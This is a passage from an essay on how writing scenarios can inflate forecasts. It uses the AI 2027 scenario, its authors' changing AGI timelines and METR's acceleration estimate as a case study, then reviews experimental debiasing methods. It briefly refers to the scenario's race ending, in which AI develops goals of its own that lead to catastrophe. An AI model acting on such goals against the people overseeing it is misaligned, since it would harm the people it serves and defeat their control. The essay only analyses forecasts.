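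The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to show what success might require and feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a version in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics believable.

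This problem differs from the usual one, which is that good futures make dull stories. The authors' failure to find a path to a long pause is some evidence that such a pause is unlikely, by the rule that a failed search should lower a forecast. But they were looking for a pause that could begin during a very close race in 2027. A pause that began earlier, or in a world where AI advanced more slowly, might have been easier to write.

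They considered the race ending more likely, but they gave different probabilities for a good outcome. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of exactly this scenario was "extremely small".

### The critics' case and the replies

Sun summarises several objections to the format. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that the story obscures how much people can still influence events and relies on its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Ben Recht thought such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued that errors in the timelines model, combined with the story, created a dangerous illusion of certainty.

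The model had a feature that makes this last objection easy to understand. It tracked the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people. In one version, that length kept doubling, and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. The authors chose this general kind of curve because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no limit on this measure. But the 10% was a judgement, and the early date depended heavily on it.

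In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI researcher writing in a personal capacity admired the scenario and thought the race ending realistic, but argued that the step-by-step method invites the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Wars, tariffs and new laws can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up, so a scenario without surprises will tend to finish too early. On this view, the detail made one path look more likely and also moved the forecast date earlier.

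Kokotajlo accepted that the format could create an illusion of certainty, and agreed that every added claim makes a story less likely, which people overlook when they commit the conjunction fallacy. Kokotajlo told Sun that the remedy was to write more scenarios, so that readers would see a tree of possible futures. The team was working on two more branches. A contest for outside scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

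These replies address the authors' own beliefs, but the critics worried mostly about readers. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which he counted as an advantage. Experiments on imagination suggest that readers who find a story more real also tend to find it more probable. Nobody seems to have asked readers for probabilities before and after they read AI 2027, so the size of any effect is unknown.

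### Forecasts during the writing

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The team now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
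|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had expected AGI in 2027 since December 2022, more than a year before the first draft of *AI 2027*, and moved away from that date during the writing. His two largest recorded changes came before he published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. His forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020, and then to 2030 that November. The question he was forecasting also changed during 2020, from human-level AI to a "point of no return", so some of the second drop may not be a change of mind.

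Lifland's median moved seven years towards the story's date while the team was writing it. Lifland partly attributes the mid-2024 change to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. The later changes followed better-than-expected benchmark scores and early results from the timelines model. After publication, corrections to that model and results from its successor helped move the median back to 2035, the same year as in mid-2024. The critics had warned that the technical appendices would make an early date look too likely to readers, and this seems to have happened to one of the authors. The story may have had no effect, since Lifland could have made the same mistake using the model alone.

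### December 2025 to August 2026

On 30 December 2025, the team released a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Comparing the two versions with Lifland's typical settings, the team traced a five-year difference to these causes:

- Less speed-up from AI helping with AI research: about two years.
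- Slower growth in computing power and staff: about one year.
- Counting the computing power that experiments need: about one year.
- New estimates for other settings: about one year, including 0.6 years because AI had progressed more slowly than expected on one measure.

The team changed their forecast mostly because they had improved the model, and only a little because of new events. They had found a bug in the old version and an unnoticed assumption that research would never get harder. The correction moved the forecast away from the scenario, so it can't easily be explained as an effect of writing the scenario.

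Kokotajlo still intuitively expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", only a year or two slower, but decided to trust the model more than this intuition. Writing the scenario may have produced the intuition, or the intuition may have come first and shaped the scenario.

The team's next forecasts were about the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

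| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, so perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's revision came from lowering the requirement.

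In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as slightly shorter but largely unchanged. They had added two methods, which extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. For Kokotajlo, both gave dates close to those of the original method. The three forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their views, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

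That update also contains a rare case of a scenario changing a forecast by a known amount. The team estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved the forecast one month earlier to account for this. The shift came from comparing the scenario's predictions with events, not from how vivid the scenario was.

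### The METR estimate

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. After eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the authors now also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason.

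They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the boldest version of their own model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. A forecaster who fully trusted that model should not simply have accepted the new figure. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up in 80% of cases where it was real and 10% where it was not. Bayes' rule then gives

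0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The authors leaned much further towards METR's figure, which is reasonable only if they had also come to doubt their model, as they had. They listed possible reasons why it had failed, but described that analysis as highly preliminary and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

The estimate itself is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence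 had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the main reason for the authors' largest revision.

The authors supported their new date with several simpler calculations, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These are less independent than they look, because some extrapolate Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does there. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, also thought it implied a dramatic acceleration. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on a draft of the post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), so her judgement isn't fully independent either.

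### Whether the story moved the forecasts

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later for about a year, then earlier when AI progressed faster than the team expected. If writing about an early date steadily made it seem more likely, his forecasts should have moved earlier during the writing and stayed early. The named cause of the November revision is METR's report, which came from outside the team, and the team would probably have reacted to it even if they had never written a scenario.

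This suggests that storytelling wasn't the only cause, though it could still have had a smaller influence. People who have spent years imagining AI that speeds up its own development may accept evidence of it more readily than others would. Or they may have understood the report better because they had already worked out what such an acceleration would mean. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to show the same report to forecasters with similar knowledge who had never written such a scenario.

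A formal test isn't possible with this record. There are only a handful of revisions, and they aren't independent because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together. The two also forecast different milestones at different times. In August, they began to assume that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, which could make a forecast date earlier even if their views hadn't changed. Most of their figures are medians, which can move predictably even when a forecaster is rational.

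That last problem matters here because Kokotajlo predicted one of the revisions. In December 2025, Kokotajlo mentioned having private information that pointed to an earlier date and expected the next update to move that way, which it did. If Kokotajlo had been forecasting the probability of an Automated Coder by a fixed date, and expected that probability to rise on average, the stated probability should already have been higher.

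Only two of Lifland's forecasts can be compared for the same event by nearly the same date. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by the middle of 2027. In August 2026, Lifland still gave 10%, although Lifland's median was now more than two years earlier. Anyone who looked only at the medians would have thought Lifland had become much more worried about the near future.

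### Earlier dates and the risk of catastrophe

Newspapers often assumed that a change in the forecast date meant a change in the level of danger. The AI Futures Project objected to several articles, including one in the *Guardian* with the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some of these articles also compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was.

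There seems to be no similar series of dated probabilities of catastrophe from these authors, so nobody can tell from these revisions how much their estimate of that risk has changed. It may well depend on the date. The MIRI researcher recalled Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that things were much more likely to go well if superintelligence arrived after 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it arrives before 2030 and 30% if it arrives later. Raising the chance of an early arrival from 40% to 80% then raises the overall risk from

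0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

to

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

The chance of an early arrival has doubled, but the risk of catastrophe has risen by less than a third. A forecaster who thought the arrival date had no effect on that risk would not have raised their estimate of it at all.

Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires estimating how likely such a pause is and how much safer it would make AI.

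## Ways to build scenarios without inflating the forecast

Nobody can say how much writing the story contributed to AI 2027's revisions, because nobody set up a comparison before the writing began. Forecasters who know they will write a scenario can plan for the problem. Researchers have tested several methods that might help, though mostly on students and on everyday questions such as who will win a game.

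### Explaining a different outcome

The simplest remedy is to explain a second outcome after the first. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments. In the first, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had given equal numbers of risky and cautious answers on a personality test. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference.

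The students then rated the relationship from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (much better). Those who had explained why risk-takers do better averaged 10.1, those who had explained the opposite averaged 5.9, and a control group averaged 8.2. Students who explained two of the three possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained. These averages would have varied much more if the students had split the difference between their two explanations. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome makes people realise the result is hard to predict, so they start to consider other possibilities without being asked.

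The third experiment was closer to real forecasting. During the 1993 baseball season, 115 fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division.

| Whose victory the fans explained first | Average chance for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% |
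| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

The second story has to be believable. The Marlins were a new team that almost everyone expected to finish last, and explaining how they could win made little difference. A forecaster who writes about a nuclear war will probably benefit just as little from then writing about the abolition of all armies, and more from writing about a crisis that ends in talks.

Even when the remedy works, it only returns people to the estimate they would have given without a scenario, and that estimate may be wrong. The control group gave the Expos a 46% chance of winning the division, although on average it ranked the Phillies, who won, slightly higher. If the Phillies' chance was also at least 46%, that left at most 8% for the other five teams combined.

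In the second experiment, some students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same football team. This removed the bias just as effectively as explaining a win for each side. But the students rated the game on a single scale with one team at each end, so they couldn't raise both teams' chances at once. Tetlock's experts could raise the chances of competing outcomes together, and their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. A forecaster may therefore not be able to correct for one disaster scenario by writing another.

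### Why a long list can backfire

Listing ten alternatives can work less well than listing a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this in *When Debiasing Backfires*, a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known result was more predictable than it really was. They had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They told most of the students who had won, but some heard it was the British and others heard it was the Gurkhas. Some then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Finally, the students estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed if they hadn't known the result.

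| What the students did | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Never learned the result | 48% |
| Learned the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned the result, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who had to list ten alternatives found it hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the war was unlikely to have ended differently. Listing two did no harm, but it may not have helped either, because the drop from 58% to 54% was not statistically significant. In a similar experiment with 56 students, those asked for ten alternatives gave the other side a 24% chance of winning, compared with 45% among those asked for two.

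These students were judging the past, but if the same thing happens with forecasts, someone who tries to list ten ways to avoid a war and gets stuck after six could end up more worried. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that listing 12 alternatives backfired for a football game and for the 2000 US presidential election, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. A forecaster who gets stuck could ask whether an arms-control negotiator would also struggle to complete the list. Two or three detailed alternatives are probably safer than a dozen sketchy ones, but the best number for forecasting is unknown.

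### Spreading probability over the full range

A forecaster can also consider alternatives by giving every possible result a probability. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a version of this called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). It divides the whole range of possible answers into intervals, and the forecaster gives each one a probability so that the total is 100%. The method is meant to counter overprecision, being too sure that an estimate is close to the truth. Haran and colleagues compared the 90% ranges people gave directly with 90% ranges calculated from their SPIES answers. The table shows how often each kind of range contained the truth.

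| Question | People | Ordinary range | SPIES range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

SPIES made people less overprecise but did not improve their best guesses, since the midpoints of their ranges were no closer to the truth. People who had used SPIES also gave wider ranges when they later answered in the ordinary way, which suggested the method had changed how they thought about the questions.

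*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) casts doubt on the idea that spreading probability over all the possible answers makes people less overconfident. In ten preregistered studies, participants gave a best guess about a sports result or other people's preferences, and some also spread probability in this way. Everyone then rated, in the same way, how likely their best guess was to be about right. Hu and Simmons expected spreading the probability to lower confidence, but it usually raised it a little. In two studies of basketball scores, it raised confidence by about five percentage points, while merely marking which scores were possible had no significant effect. People put most of the probability near their best guess, and this seems to have convinced them that they had been right.

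Hu and Simmons also failed to replicate the wider ranges afterwards. They suggest that SPIES ranges are wide partly because people feel they should put some probability in every interval. In the basketball studies, more than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to scores they hadn't marked as possible.

Putting some probability in every interval could badly distort forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability over the number of people who will die in wars during the next ten years, and five of the eight intervals describe catastrophes. If the forecaster puts 2% in each of those five because leaving them empty feels wrong, the total chance of catastrophe becomes 10%. A method that usefully widens a forecast of next year's inflation might therefore double a forecast of nuclear war. Haran and colleagues had not tested SPIES on events that either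 happen or don't, such as an earthquake. Until someone does, it seems safer to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe first and then divide that probability among catastrophes of different sizes.

### Routes to safety and totals of 100%

Support theory predicts that people will judge a catastrophe more likely after listing ways it could happen, and less likely after listing ways to avoid it. Balanced unpacking uses both effects. For every scenario that ends in catastrophe, the forecaster writes one that avoids it, with the same detail and effort. Experiments support each effect separately, but nobody seems to have tested balanced unpacking on forecasts of catastrophe.

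Lists of equal length may not cancel out. Take a forecaster for whom catastrophe has a support of 1 and safety has 19, which gives 5%. If four routes to disaster and four routes to safety each add 1.4 to their side, the probability becomes

2.4 / (2.4 + 20.4) = 10.5%

With no routes to safety, the estimate would have been 11.2%, so the balanced list has hardly helped. Real routes to safety may add more than 1.4, because they are more familiar and each is more likely. Still, four stories on each side won't necessarily leave the estimate unbiased.

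Two stories are easiest to match when they begin the same way. For example, a border clash leads to war in one and to talks in the other, and the forecaster has to explain why the outcomes differ. But if a clash has only a 10% chance of happening, both stories leave out the 90% chance that it doesn't happen. The forecaster needs a third story in which no clash occurs, even if that story mostly describes routine patrols and working telephone lines.

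Requiring the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes to add up to 100% should catch the inflation Tetlock observed. "War" and "pandemic" aren't exclusive, because both can happen in the same decade, so a better list would be "war comes first", "a pandemic comes first" and "neither". The list needs more than two outcomes, or the rule will catch little of the inflation.

If a forecaster's probabilities add up to more than 100% after writing scenarios, scaling them all down in proportion can leave most of the inflation in place. Suppose they start with 5% for war, 5% for a pandemic and 90% for neither, and after a week of writing they give 12%, 7% and 90%, which add up to 109%. Scaling down gives 11%, 6.4% and 82.6%. War keeps six of the seven points it gained, while "neither" loses more than seven, although the forecaster never meant to change it. It would be better to ask, for each added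 point, which outcome has become less likely and why. If there is no reason for "neither" to fall below 90%, war and a pandemic have to come back down to a total of 10%.

The Good Judgment Project didn't test its warning about such totals separately from the rest of its scenario course.

### Turning the story into questions

Forecasters can check some early steps of a scenario about 2036 years before they can check the whole scenario. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose using such steps to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners imagine several futures and derive a cluster of short-term questions from each. Forecasters then estimate the answers, which help show which future is emerging.

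Conditional trees, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used with experts on AI risk, arrange such questions in sequence. The forecaster chooses an event that will soon either happen or not, estimates its probability, and gives a forecast of catastrophe for each case. Each answer can lead to another question. In the earlier example, a nuclear arms treaty had a 20% chance of lapsing. A second question might be whether one side would then move missiles to the border, which the forecaster thinks 40% likely.

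| What happens | Chance | Forecast of war afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty lapses and missiles move | 8% | 35% |
| Treaty lapses but missiles stay put | 12% | 5% |
| Treaty stays in force | 80% | 2% |

The three forecasts, weighted by the chance of each branch, average 5%. The tree shows that raising this to 12%, with the other figures unchanged, would require raising the chance that the treaty lapses from 20% to 67%. A forecaster who has only written a story will find that hard to defend. The tree also commits the forecaster to dropping to 2% if the treaty survives, whereas someone who remembers only the story may stay at 12%.

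The method relies on people knowing how they would react to an answer, and in the experiments on supposing and learning they were poor at this. A tree is also of little use for a disaster that gives no early sign. No one has tested whether building a tree keeps a scenario from inflating a forecast.

### Asking for surprises

Some scenario planners worry more about missing a disaster than about exaggerating one. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) changes one word in the standard two-by-two method. At one stage, planners take a group of related causes and choose "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" results it could have. Derbyshire and colleagues ask for "surprising" results instead. They argue that people judge plausibility by what they already know, while a surprise by definition conflicts with it.

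They tested the change online with 264 people who had a degree or equivalent. Participants saw diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths and house prices, together with the figures for August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in England in February 2022 and for the median British house price in August 2022. They were told to give either "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values. The table gives the rough average gap between the high and low values.

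| Word in the instructions | Deaths in the month | House price |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 25,000 | £193,000 |
| Plausible | 7,400 | £91,000 |
| Probable | 5,100 | £76,000 |

"Surprising" produced significantly wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable" for both deaths and house prices. The figure for deaths is unreliable because a few enormous answers seem to have pulled it up. "Plausible" and "probable" differed significantly only for house prices, and the difference was small. Calling scenarios "plausible" may therefore not let planners avoid talking about probability.

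The experiment measured how far apart the values were, not how accurate they were or how likely people thought they were, so we don't know how imagining a surprising disaster changes a forecaster's probability. The word "surprising" might help by reminding forecasters that they didn't expect the event. But imagining the event could also make it seem more likely, as in the experiments on elections and football. It seems best to use "surprising" when looking for neglected dangers and to estimate their probability separately. Participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, while a real exercise can take a group several days.

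### Separating writers from underwriters

One way to separate building scenarios from estimating their probability is to give the two tasks to different people. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. An agency (an insurer, a charity or a government body, for example) writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who decide what insurers should charge for a risk, then estimate how likely the story is over a given period and how large the losses would be, taking into account any real events in the meantime. The agency combines their figures into a new estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next story.

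The proposal is modelled on a US government programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The insurers had to estimate their losses but not the probability of the attack, so the programme is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

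Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that the writers and underwriters should stay independent and that the stories should describe causes and possible countermeasures in detail. They expect the process to reveal dangers that nobody had imagined and to restrain excessive pessimism by making people put a number on each story. They have not tested this proposal with real underwriters.

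Underwriters should be less swayed by a scenario than someone who spent a week inventing it. But they still read it, and students who read finished scenarios became more confident in their forecasts. The chance of a bomb on the exact corner and at the exact hour described is also close to zero, so underwriters have to price a class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class is.

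Adding up the probabilities may cause a larger error. Suppose underwriters give each of 40 scenarios a 0.2% chance, for a total of 8%. If asked for the chance of any such disaster, they might have said 3%. People's separate estimates often add up to too much, and if scenarios overlap, the sum counts the same disaster twice. The agency should also ask for one overall estimate and investigate any large gap between it and the sum.

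### A protocol for the forecaster at 5%

The forecaster who went from 5% to 12% could combine several of these methods. The evidence for each step varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record the estimate and expected evidence first | Tetlock used such records to detect bias, but whether they prevent it is untested |
| Write a believable alternative | Experiments on firefighters and sports |
| Stop at two or three alternatives | Experiments on past events only |
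| Give each story equal detail | Experiments on each effect separately |
| Estimate again after a delay | An inference |
| Compare with people who saw only the evidence | An inference |

On the first day, the forecaster writes down the exact question, such as whether two named states will exchange nuclear strikes by the end of 2036, and their forecast, say 5%. They note how much of the 5% covers routes to war they can't yet name, so that discovering a new route doesn't automatically raise the total. They also estimate how likely they are to come up with a convincing route if war is coming, and how likely if it isn't. These two estimates determine how much coming up with one can raise the forecast.

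Forecasters can spend equal time on three stories: a border clash that leads to war, the same clash ending in talks, and a decade without a clash. As they write, they keep a list of facts that others could check, such as a broken hotline or a working backup. The list has to include reassuring facts from the two stories without war, or it will only repeat the bias of the disaster story.

Forecasters can repeat a forecast after a delay, to let the vividness of the scenarios fade. For example, a forecaster might say 12% at the end of a week of building scenarios, then 10% a month later, answering the same question in the same format without rereading the scenarios and with no relevant news in between. A week's delay may be too short, since in one experiment people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. Nobody knows whether a month is enough.

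Meanwhile, some colleagues who haven't read the stories give their own estimates, read the list of facts, and estimate again. Suppose their average rises from 6% to 9%. The odds of war, which are its probability divided by the probability of no war, have gone up by a factor of

(9/91) / (6/94) = 1.55

Applying the same factor to the forecaster's original 5% gives about 7.5%. The facts would then account for a rise of about 2.5 points, and the forecaster still has to explain the rest of the increase to 10%.

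Asking only one colleague would be a poor check. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, one colleague's change has a margin of error of about 8 points, while the average of 16 has a margin of about 2. The colleagues may also have missed how the facts fit together, since they were given only a list. The forecaster can write the missing argument in a few plain sentences and ask them again. If they still don't change their estimates, the forecaster has little reason to go much above 7.5%.
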